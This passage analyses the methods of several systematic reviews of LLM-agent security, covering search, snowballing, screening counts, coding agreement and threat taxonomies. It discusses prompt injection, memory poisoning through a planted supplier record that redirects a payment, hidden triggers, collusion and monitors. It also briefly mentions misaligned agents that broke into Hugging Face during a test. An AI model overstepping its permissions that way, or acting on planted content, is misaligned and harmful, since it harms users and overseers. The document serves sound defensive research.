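Search dates matter more here than in a slower field. Metin and colleagues searched in August 2025. By 27 April 2026, Ling and colleagues had collected 81 papers from that year, about a third of their corpus, all of which appeared after the earlier search. Their review and Chu's both stopped collecting papers in April 2026, so neither could cover the breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere that July.

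### Following citations

Keyword searches miss papers with unusual vocabulary, so reviewers also follow citations. Wohlin set out a procedure for this in 2014 and called it snowballing. The reviewer starts with a few relevant papers, reads their reference lists to find earlier work (backward snowballing), and looks up later papers that cite them (forward snowballing).

Snowballing can supply most of the papers in a review. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed agents that do security work, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in code. Their keyword search produced 108 candidates, of which they kept 48. Snowballing from those 48 expanded the pool to 144, and 100 papers passed the final check. At least 52 of those 100 came from snowballing, because the keyword search supplied at most 48.

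Snowballing, or following citations, finds different studies depending on which papers the reviewer starts from. Chu started from three: one on agents that alternate reasoning with action, a survey of threats to agents, and *Not what you've signed up for*, which described indirect prompt injection. Later papers on injection nearly always cite the last of these, so snowballing finds them easily. It is less likely to find work by researchers who cite none of the three, such as some database researchers. Chu's starting papers therefore probably led to more research on injection than on other threats. Snowballing also works poorly for very new papers, because few others have cited them yet.

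### Language models as search assistants

Ling and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. They gave it their current list of papers and asked it for related work that used different vocabulary, other names for benchmarks, and branches of research missing from the list, such as memory poisoning. They checked each suggestion against the original source and decided themselves whether to include it.

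These checks should keep out papers the model invented, but they cannot find papers it never suggested. Ling and colleagues warn that the model may favour well-known benchmarks, popular terms and papers that are easy to find on the public web, which would make large topics look even larger. Asking about missing branches has the opposite effect, at least for the branches somebody thought to mention. Nobody can tell which effect was stronger, because the researchers did not keep complete search logs or report how many papers came from each source.

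### From 1,634 records to 116 papers

PRISMA, a reporting standard from medicine, includes a checklist and a flow diagram that shows how many records the reviewers had left after each stage. Chu's flow, which follows this model, looks like this:

| Stage | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Search of four databases | – | 1,634 |
| Removal of duplicates | 513 | 1,121 |
| Reading of titles and abstracts | 808 | 313 |
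| Reading of full texts | 197 | 116 |

Nearly a third of the records were duplicates, mostly because several databases index the same paper. Software can match identical titles, but it often misses a preprint that later appears under a new title. The MINJA study, for example, has circulated under two titles. Chu's reference list contains *Not what you've signed up for* twice, as a preprint and as a workshop paper. Ling and colleagues merged four such pairs at the end of their selection. When a paper has two versions, Baek and colleagues keep the peer-reviewed one.

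Screening titles and abstracts is quick and removes the most papers. Chu rejected 808 at this stage because they did not concern agents, did not concern security, or only stated a position. Chu then read the remaining 313 in full, since an abstract may mention agents when the experiments test only a model, and kept 37 per cent of them.

Reviews start counting records at different stages of selection, so their figures are hard to compare. Chu kept about 10 per cent of the records left after removing duplicates, and Metin and colleagues kept 15 per cent (30 of 203). Ling and colleagues kept about 90 per cent, evidently because their 275 records had already been screened. Nie and colleagues also combined six agent terms with nine security terms, but they report only 108 candidates, compared with Chu's 1,634. Both searches included Google Scholar, where such common words normally return many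 thousands of results, so each count presumably leaves out some unrecorded screening.

### A flow that does not add up

Ling and colleagues report that they checked 275 records in detail, excluded 25 and retained 251, but 275 minus 25 is 250. After merging four duplicates they arrive at 247 papers, which is correct only if they started from 251. The same numbers appear in the text and in the selection table, so the discrepancy is not a misprint in one place.

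Their counts of papers by year and by type each add up to 247, so the final total is probably correct and the mistake is more likely in the 275 or the 25. The list of venues adds up to 248 and includes the International Conference on Machine Learning on two rows. The paper's submission history contains only the original version of 9 June 2026, so no correction has appeared there.

A discrepancy of one record in 275 cannot change any of the review's conclusions, but Ling and colleagues present the screening, unlike the search, as the part of their work that others can audit. Counting the entries in their exclusion log would show which number is wrong.

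### What counts as a study of agents

Almost any attack on a language model could also affect an agent built on that model. A review that included every study of such attacks would cover all of language model security, so reviewers require something specific to agents. Ling and colleagues accept a paper only if it is substantially about agent security and involves at least one agent feature, such as calling tools, planning, lasting memory or messages between agents. Baek and colleagues reject a study if its only connection to agents is that someone could in theory use the same attack on one.

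Both reviews would exclude a paper about a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, because this is a generic jailbreak. The paper would qualify if the researchers gave the same prompt to an agent with a browser and a payment tool and measured what it bought.

*AgentPoison* clearly qualifies because its planted records enter an agent's memory and change the agent's actions. PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false documents for a language model to retrieve, is harder to classify. Chu uses it as the standard example of memory poisoning across sessions, but a reviewer applying the stricter rule could reject it by arguing that a system that only looks things up and answers questions has no agent loop.

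Ling and colleagues exclude benchmarks that measure only capability, such as how many office tasks an agent can finish. The agents in these benchmarks have tools, planning and perhaps memory, but they face no attacker. AgentDojo qualifies because it adds prompt injections to the office tasks.

Reviewers do not always follow their own selection criteria. Chu excludes work on model safety without an agentic context, but includes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for hidden triggers in language models, and NeuroStrike, an attack on individual neurons in a model, among the new papers in the corpus. Both are evidently studies of models. Chu's list of ten agent security benchmarks also includes AgentBench, which Chu describes as having no adversarial tests. Decisions like these raise the number of papers on the underlying model and lower the share that concerns agents.

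A review's inclusion rule can also affect its results. Ling and colleagues accept only papers with an agent feature, which partly explains why their corpus contains so many papers on tools.

Searches for papers on the security of agents also find papers on agents that do security work, so reviewers must decide whether to include them. Nie and colleagues select these papers and leave out general research on the security of agents. Metin and colleagues do the reverse. Chu takes a middle position and includes papers on agents that break into software by themselves, because they show what an agent could do with too much authority.

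Reviewers must also decide whether to count other reviews. The corpus of Ling and colleagues includes 32 surveys and 12 reports, and most of the reports come from companies. Reviewers can label a survey with every attack it describes, so the count for a much-discussed attack can rise without any new experiment.

### Preprints and peer review

More than two-thirds of the papers that Ling and colleagues collected are preprints. Without them, the corpus would shrink from 247 papers to 78, with attack papers falling from 66 to 19 and defence papers from 64 to 16. Attack papers would still slightly outnumber defence papers, by three instead of two. The main loss would be that the review could describe less of the field.

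The reviews by Nie and colleagues and by Metin and colleagues include only peer-reviewed work. Because peer review can take many months, this rule makes new topics look less studied than they are. Including preprints gives a more current picture, but it gives unreviewed papers, whose claims may change before publication, the same weight as reviewed ones.

Peer review is also an uneven standard. Nie and colleagues selected 100 papers from 73 venues, 58 of which supplied one paper each. Four papers appeared at USENIX Security, a leading conference, while others appeared at small meetings whose referees may have been much less demanding.

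### Citation thresholds and their exceptions

Chu tries to separate the important preprints from the rest by requiring at least 20 citations for any preprint from before 2025. Papers at listed leading conferences qualify whatever their citation count. The citation threshold favours popular topics, well-known authors and older preprints, since a preprint from January 2023 had more than three years to collect citations and one from December 2024 had about 16 months. Chu adds that the rule works against industry research, which companies often publish as preprints and blog posts.

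Newer preprints had too little time to collect citations, so Chu admitted them if they addressed an area where the corpus had few papers. Of 44 papers from January 2025 to April 2026, 18 had reached 20 citations and 26 were admitted under this exception. But Chu's chart of papers by year shows 31 for 2025 and 22 for early 2026, a total of 53. If the chart is right, Chu gives no reason for admitting nine of the papers.

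Under the exception, a 2026 preprint with five citations could be included if it covered a rare kind of attack, but not if it covered ordinary prompt injection. Chu's neglected areas therefore contain more papers than they would if the same rule applied to every topic, and the actual gaps in research may be wider than Chu reports.

The same rule can make a neglected area appear to grow. Chu says research on memory attacks across sessions is gaining momentum because the number of papers doubled from three to six. Two of the three new papers, including *MemoryGraft*, are preprints that probably entered through the exception. If so, part of the growth comes from admitting papers because the category was small. Chu reports that leaving out all 26 papers would not change the main finding about gaps.

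### Requiring public artifacts

Baek and colleagues apply their strictest rule to the 22 attack studies. Each study must include an experiment that attacks an agent, describe the method in enough detail to analyse, and have at least one public artifact. A reviewer can use the artifact to check what the researchers did, which a short description in a paper often leaves unclear. Baek and colleagues note that a public artifact may still be incomplete or fail to run.

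The rule probably favours tests that are easy to release, such as a fixed set of attack texts run on an open-source agent. Researchers who find a flaw in a commercial product have good reason to withhold working attack code, and a company that tests its own agents may keep everything private. Records from long experiments with human participants are also hard to release because they contain private conversations. The 22 studies may therefore make research look more focused on short, artificial tests than it is.

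Baek and colleagues also examine 11 benchmarks, but ten of them are connected with studies among the 22. Because the benchmarks and the attack studies are largely the same work, finding the same gap in both is weak evidence. Baek and colleagues limit their conclusions to the studies they selected and do not claim that research is missing elsewhere.

### Coding and agreement

A reviewer codes a paper by filling in a fixed set of fields. Ling and colleagues give each paper one main type, such as attack or defence, and allow several labels for most technical fields. In their codebook, they distinguish "web content", which an agent reads while browsing, from "tool outputs", which a tool returns when the agent calls it. The paper-price page in the office example fits both definitions, because the assistant opened it with a browsing tool. If some coders chose one label and some chose both, the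 counts would depend on who coded which paper.

Reviewers can measure this by having two people code the same papers separately. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 papers, and each decides that ten concern memory. They agree on 90 papers, which looks good. But by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent, so

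κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

In this example, each coder chose the memory label for ten papers, so both would report the same total, but they agreed on only five of the papers.

None of the three reviews gives a figure for agreement between coders. Ling and colleagues did not keep each coder's separate work, so nobody can calculate one now. They therefore make no claim about agreement and warn against treating their counts as exact measurements. Chu coded all 116 papers alone. A single coder may apply the rules more consistently than a group, but if that coder misreads a rule, the mistake affects every paper and there is no disagreement to reveal it.

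A second coder might well have classified *AgentPoison* differently, because Chu's rules and definitions are inconsistent for records that stay inactive until a trigger phrase appears. Chu claims only that the count in each cell of the grid is accurate to within plus or minus one, so a cell with one paper could have a true count of zero, one or two.

When a paper was hard to classify, Chu assigned it to the lower layer of the agent's architecture and the faster kind of attack. This rule makes the gaps Chu finds in research on upper layers and slower attacks look wider, while the exception for recent preprints makes them look narrower. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Chu varied the coding in a sensitivity analysis, and the results suggest that the gaps are real. Chu has also published the label of every paper, so another researcher could repeat the coding and measure how well the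 two sets of labels agree.

Nie and colleagues record only what a paper explicitly describes, so an empty field in their coding table can also mislead. If a paper does not mention that a person approved the agent's actions, the field stays empty even if someone did. Such tables tend to understate routine features that authors do not think worth mentioning.

### Combining the results

Reviews of agent security mostly count papers, whereas medical reviews often pool several trials into one estimate of how well a treatment works. Pooling would seldom make sense for agent security because studies use different models and attackers, and some calculate success rates per attempt while others calculate them per scenario.

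Many papers receive several labels, so the counts often exceed the number of papers. Chu's 116 papers produce 144 entries in the grid, so a share of the entries is not a share of the papers. Readers can also infer from the labels tests that never took place. Suppose a study tries prompt injection on a single agent and memory poisoning on a group. Baek and colleagues would give it labels for both attacks and both arrangements, although the study never tried memory poisoning on the single agent. They warn against reading the labels as combinations.

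Counting papers also gives each one equal weight, so a memory poisoning experiment with one pair of patients adds as much to the total as one that covers ten agents.

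## How the reviews classify threats and what their counts show

How the reviews divide up threats partly determines which gaps appear in their totals. Ling and colleagues sort papers by stage of the agent loop and by the route an attack takes into it. Chu sorts them by the layer of the system under attack and by the delay before the harm. Baek and colleagues use four labels: the affected part, the trust boundary, the violated security property and the kind of system tested.

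### One false record under three schemes

In the earlier example of the false supplier record, an email in March plants a new account number for Harlow, and in April the assistant pays £480 into that account.

Under the scheme of Ling and colleagues, the attack gets the stage labels input and memory for March, then memory, planning, decision, tool execution and output for April. It also gets labels for its threat surfaces, the places where hostile material enters or the parts of the system it touches. These would be memory and, because a mailbox tool returned the email, tool outputs. In their seven-part model, memory poisoning happens when input or a tool result enters memory (I/T → M) and the memory later influences a plan (M → P). A defender can act at either step, by holding the new account number until someone confirms it or by refusing to plan a payment from an unconfirmed record. But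 a paper's labels form an unordered set, so the counts lose the order of the steps, and no label shows that a month passed.

Chu divides an agent system into seven layers: the trained model, its reasoning, its memory, its use of tools, its coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of packages and tool servers around it, and governance, which covers logs and accountability. Combining these with the four classes of delay gives a grid of 28 cells. The false record belongs in the cell for memory and attacks across sessions, so a defender can see the need to compare sessions instead of inspecting each one alone. A rule in the payment software could still save the money, but the cell does not show this because that software belongs to the tool layer.

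Baek and colleagues write a threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩,

where S is the affected surface, B the trust boundary, P the violated property and A the tested architecture. The false record affects memory and tools, and it crosses the boundary between the agent and its mailbox service. It violates the integrity of the agent's knowledge. It also violates what they call trust integrity, because the assistant treated a stranger's claim as established fact. Goal integrity survives, since the assistant was still doing what the manager asked. In the version of the email with an instruction in small print, the attacker's goal displaces hers, so this scheme separates two attacks that end with the same theft. The last label stays empty until somebody tests the attack. A test on one assistant would earn the label "single-agent", which would not mean that groups of agents are safe.

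| Scheme | Labels for the false record | Easy to see | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Input, memory, planning, decision, tool execution, output; tool outputs and memory as surfaces | Where a defender could step in | The delay |
| Chu | Memory, across sessions | Why one session's log is not enough | The payment, and the rule that could stop it |
| Baek and colleagues | Memory and tools; agent–service boundary; knowledge and trust integrity; no tested architecture yet | That the manager's goal stayed intact | The order of events and the delay |

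### The OWASP and MITRE catalogues

Companies can also turn to catalogues written for practitioners. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes top-ten lists of security risks, including one for language model applications, and runs a separate Agentic Security Initiative. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Baek and colleagues consulted OWASP and ATLAS to find threats that academic papers might not yet cover.

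Chu objects that such catalogues describe what an attacker does without showing where a defender should put a control. In Chu's comparison, OWASP's label for prompt injection covers three very different attacks: false documents planted for a model to retrieve, a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent, and a string of characters computed to defeat a model's safety training. Checking the source of a document might stop the planted documents but would not stop the computed string. The malicious Postmark package shares another label with a flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot that let project files run commands. Checks on packages would address the Postmark case, while the Copilot flaw needs limits on what the agent does with the files it reads.

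The objection is fair, but Chu chose the five examples and took the labels from OWASP's list for language model applications, so the comparison does not show whether OWASP's work on agents has the same weakness. A common label is also useful because a company that reports an incident needs a name that others will recognise. A catalogue of techniques can keep the order of events, which the other schemes lose. For example, the thief sends a plausible email, waits for the assistant to store it, and then collects the next payment.

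### A theorem that depends on its assumptions

Chu uses the seven layers to argue that a defence at one layer has no power against an attack at another. Let Rᵢ be the data that belongs to layer i, such as stored embeddings for memory or tool results for the tool layer. Chu makes three assumptions. The layers share no data, so Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅ for any two different layers. The defence d reads only Rᵢ. The attack a places its payload only in Rⱼ. It follows that

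Pr(d stops a) = baseline,

where the baseline is the chance of stopping the attack without d. The proof is short: the defence receives the same input with or without the attack, so it behaves the same way in both cases.

The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The false account number enters through a tool result, moves into memory, and reappears a month later in a payment request. Software that reads only payment requests could block that request, because the number is not in the company's supplier register. Chu's three worked examples of dangerous attacks also cross at least two layers each, so the theorem does not apply to the attacks Chu worries about most.

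Chu justifies the second assumption by saying that most defences in use read from a single layer. But five of the 15 classes of defence in Chu's table, including input filters, sandboxes and human approval, protect two layers.

The theorem supports a check that designers can make, because a defence can stop only attacks that change something it reads. For each route into the system, they can ask which software would receive different input during an attack. In the office example, the payment software would receive a different account number, but that helps only if it has a trusted number to compare it with.

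### Growth and concentration

Ling and colleagues collected 3 papers from 2023, 42 from 2024 and 121 from 2025. By 27 April 2026 they had found 81 from that year, a rate that would give about 250 for the full year, twice the figure for 2025. Chu's smaller collection suggests the same rate of growth.

The table gives the threats that Ling and colleagues recorded most often among their 247 papers. A paper can count towards several rows.

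| Threat | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 142 | 57% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 86 | 35% |
| Unsafe instructions from users | 43 | 17% |
| Malicious tools | 34 | 14% |
| Theft of data | 31 | 13% |
| Memory poisoning | 24 | 10% |
| Failures of coordination between agents | 14 | 6% |

About six times as many papers cover prompt injection as memory poisoning, but the two overlap, since an injection is a common way to plant a false record. The size of the gap, and whether memory seems neglected, also depends on what is counted. Memory poisoning is the threat in 24 papers, memory safety is a research topic in 32, and memory is one of the stages of the loop in 82.

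The planning label applies to 227 papers and the input label to 225, each more than nine in ten, so these labels hardly distinguish one paper from another. The coordination label, which applies to only 20 papers, is much more informative about a study.

Single agents are the main subject of 200 papers and groups of agents of 47. The yearly shares correspond to 4 papers on groups in 2024, 29 in 2025 and 14 in early 2026. The number of papers on groups rose clearly from 2024 to 2025, but their share of all papers fell from 24 per cent in 2025 to 17 per cent in early 2026. Ling and colleagues read this as sustained attention, though the numbers are too small to show further growth or decline.

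Research is also spread unevenly across settings. Web browsing appears in 93 papers and software engineering in 63, compared with 34 for financial tools and 28 each for healthcare and robots. Ling and colleagues point out that an error in these less studied settings can do more damage.

### Attention, evidence and importance

Ling and colleagues warn against treating their counts as a ranking of risks. They distinguish how often researchers study a problem, how strong the evidence about it is, and how much it matters in real systems. Their counts directly measure only how often researchers study it.

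The attention prompt injection receives in the 142 papers is supported by the results of Gray Swan's public competition and by the EchoLeak flaw in a commercial product. Memory poisoning has fewer papers, and experiments have given conflicting results on how well an attack works once an agent's memory contains genuine records. For malicious tools, one of the most useful pieces of evidence is a real incident involving the Postmark package.

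The reviews also differ on how much attention memory receives. Baek and colleagues find that their 22 attack studies concentrate on reasoning, memory and tools, whereas Ling and colleagues treat memory as an emerging concern. The difference may be partly due to Baek and colleagues' requirement for public artifacts. They also list persistent and long-running threats among the less studied ones. Their findings suggest that researchers often poison an agent's memory but seldom track the effects for long.

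Importance depends on things that no count of papers includes. A company could estimate its expected yearly loss from an attack as

L = n × p × c,

where n is the number of exposures in a year, p the chance that one succeeds and c the cost of a success. Suppose the office receives 300 malicious emails a year, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a £480 theft. The expected loss is £288. If a compromised email package has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching the office in a year, but would expose correspondence worth £50,000, the expected loss is £500. These figures are invented, but they show how a less studied threat can deserve more of a company's money.

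Unauthorised actions with no outside attacker fit the schemes badly. Ling and colleagues have no row for them among their main threats. Baek and colleagues include misaligned behaviour only if an attacker causes it, somebody implants it or it is exploitable as a security failure. Chu covers it under the name "agentic insider threat", but defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly in every test before release. Chu's conclusion that no test before release can detect it therefore follows from the definition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so at least some of this behaviour appears before a product reaches customers.

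### Chu's under-studied zone

Chu's main finding is about the three upper layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) and the two slowest classes of delay. The table shows how many entries are in each cell of the grid.

| Layer | Immediate | Within a session | Across sessions | Not bounded by sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
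| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| Tool use | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

The six cells where the upper layers meet the slow attacks hold 9 entries, or 6.3 per cent of the total. The share stayed below 9 per cent when Chu varied the coding. It is low partly because the six cells make up only 21 per cent of the grid, but an even spread would still put about 31 entries in them, about 22 more than they hold.

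The totals in the margins explain almost all of it. The upper layers have 38 entries and the slow classes have 39. If slow attacks made up the same share of the work at every layer, the zone would hold

38 × 39 / 144 ≈ 10.3

entries, and Chu found 9. Slow attacks account for 24 per cent of the entries in the upper layers and 28 per cent in the lower ones, a difference of one or two papers. Researchers have done less work on the upper layers and less on slow attacks, but the grid gives no sign that they avoid the combination in particular. A funder who wanted to close the gap could support work on either.

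The zone's count of 9 entries may also be too high. Chu notes that two of the three papers on governance and the slowest attacks are about model weights and also count towards the reasoning layer. Without them, the zone has 7 entries.

### How Chu judged severity

Chu adds that these neglected cells contain the most severe threats and describes an inverse correlation between severity and research effort. Calculating a correlation would require a severity figure for each cell, but the main text of the survey has no severity scale or scores.

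It gives three examples instead: secret collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misaligned agents. By Chu's own classification, only misaligned agents clearly belong in the zone. Memory is one of the lower layers, and Chu's table of research gaps lists secret collusion among the attacks that do harm immediately or within a session.

According to Chu, the tool layer, which is outside the zone, has the most documented real-world attacks on working agents. Chu classifies attacks like the one on Postmark as harm within a session, which also puts them outside the zone.

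A better reason to take slow attacks seriously is that an attack nobody notices for months can do damage throughout that time, as a false account number would if the office paid Harlow every month. Delay is therefore part of severity, but assessors still need to measure severity itself. A slow attack that changes which paper the office buys is less serious than an immediate one that empties its account. Even with an established scale, assessors can disagree, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak.

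### Cells without a defence

Chu also maps defences onto the grid and finds none in 7 of the 28 cells. Chu reports documented attacks in three of those seven, but that count appears too low. The grid of papers has entries in six of the seven, and the cell for dormant attacks on trained models includes NeuroStrike, which Chu describes as a demonstrated attack.

With so few defence papers, many cells would be empty whatever researchers chose to study. Chu gives the number of these papers as 18 in one place and 15 in another. If 18 papers each landed in one cell at random, the expected number of empty cells would be

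28 × (27/28)¹⁸ ≈ 15.

Chu's map does better than this because it records classes of defence, and most classes cover more than one cell, giving 43 entries in total. If those entries were placed at random, 28 × (27/28)⁴³ ≈ 6 cells would be empty, about as many as Chu found.

The calculation shows that the number of empty cells is poor evidence of neglect. It does not show that the gaps are harmless, because defences aren't distributed at random. Each gap has to be judged on separate evidence. For example, Chu cites experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove hidden triggers from trained models, which is worrying regardless of how many cells are empty.

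A filled cell can be just as misleading, because Chu records which threats a defence is said to cover, not how well it works. Tools for interpreting a model's internal workings count towards eight cells, although Chu doubts that they help much beyond immediate attacks. Human approval is the only defence on the map for attacks on tool use across sessions. But the map's 15 classes of defence leave out information-flow control, which could label a stored account number and track it into a later payment.

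### Many defences and no established combination

Ling and colleagues found 64 defence papers, almost as many as the 66 on attacks. They say there is no standard set of defences because each kind protects a different part of the loop and relies on different conditions. Ranking sources depends on the model's judgement. Monitoring works only if the monitor receives the agent's plans and tool calls. Fine-grained permissions require a framework that supports them. Sandboxes limit damage but also limit what the agent can do. Most of the work addresses the step from input to plan or the step from decision to tool call, so memory and coordination have much less protection.

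Two defences also have to be tested together, because their combined effect can't be calculated from their separate results. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 10 per cent of attacks. Together they miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if the same attacks fool both. If each wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless jobs, the pair stops between 5 and 10 per cent.

Chu's 15 classes alone form 105 pairs and 455 sets of three that could be tested jointly. Varying the model, the task or the attacker would add more tests.

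The reviews offer informed suggestions in place of such tests. Ling and colleagues propose layers of defense for four kinds of agent. An assistant with memory would get source labels on its records, a way to revoke or expire those records, and a check before any action that relies on them. An assistant that works with other agents would also need role limits and monitoring of messages. Ling and colleagues present the list as their reading of the literature, not a validated standard. They are most confident about restricting permissions, which they consider close to necessary for any agent that can act on the outside world.

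Chu goes further and gives recipes for defending against seven kinds of attack, and says every control in a recipe is necessary. The evidence for this claim comes from separate papers, not from tests that remove one control at a time. For instance, the recipe against memory poisoning includes checking whether similar memories agree, which may not work for isolated facts such as account numbers. The recipes also repeatedly require three things that Chu says the literature does not yet provide: audits of memory across sessions, trust labels on tool results, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did.

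### What the tests measure

Researchers could compare individual defences more easily if they used the same tests, but few benchmarks are widely shared. AgentDojo is the most reused in the collection of Ling and colleagues, appearing in 30 papers, or about one in eight. InjecAgent follows with 11, and no other security benchmark appears in more than 4. AgentDojo's fixed attacks also no longer work on the newest models, so a defence tested on those models may only be stopping attacks that would have failed without it.

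The choice of measure is just as uneven.

| Measure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 129 |
| Task success rate | 59 |
| Accuracy | 41 |
| Utility | 22 |
| Refusal rate | 13 |
| False positive rate | 13 |
| Latency | 8 |
| Cost | 7 |

The count of 22 papers that report utility understates how often researchers check whether an agent still works, because some of the 59 papers that report task success measure much the same thing. Papers that only demonstrate an attack also have less need to report utility, so the fairest comparison is with the 64 defence papers. Even if all 13 papers that report false positives are defence papers, about four in five defence papers do not report a false positive rate.

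That omission can make a useless defence look effective. Chu gives the example of one that stops 95 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 40 per cent of legitimate behaviour. In the office, it would hold up 40 of every 100 genuine invoices. Chu also recommends testing each defence twice, against a fixed attack and against an attacker who can study the defence and adapt. Baek and colleagues found few adaptive tests in the studies they selected.

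### Several sessions and several agents

Chu concludes that progress against slow attacks is impossible to measure, because none of ten agent benchmarks tests an attack across sessions or over a longer period. Ling and colleagues report that one of the ten, Agent Security Bench, includes memory poisoning and hidden triggers, but a test can plant a record and exploit it within a single session. Chu's collection also contains BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for dormant triggers, but it tests models rather than agents.

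Other tests from 2026 have begun to fill the gap. *MemoryDojo* and the tests of MemGhost both cover more than one session, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Ling and colleagues name AgentLeak as another benchmark that moves towards testing groups of agents. Researchers therefore now have some ways to measure such attacks, but these tests are too new and too different from one another to serve as a common standard.

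The tests may also be too short. Chu recommends at least five changes of session between planting a record and exploiting it. A longer test gives the agent time to merge the record with others, copy it into summaries or discard it, and any of these could change the result. A test that covers the office would need several sessions and several agents at once, since the thief's account number can return from the bookkeeping agent after the manager has cleaned the assistant's memory.

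Long tests are harder to repeat. Baek and colleagues find that researchers often don't record an agent's full state while it runs, even when they release their code or attack texts. To repeat a test of the false Harlow record, another team would need the contents of the assistant's memory before the email arrived, the versions of the model and tools, and the records retrieved at each step. With only the text of the email, the team might see the attack fail and not know whether the cause was a better model, a different memory or chance.
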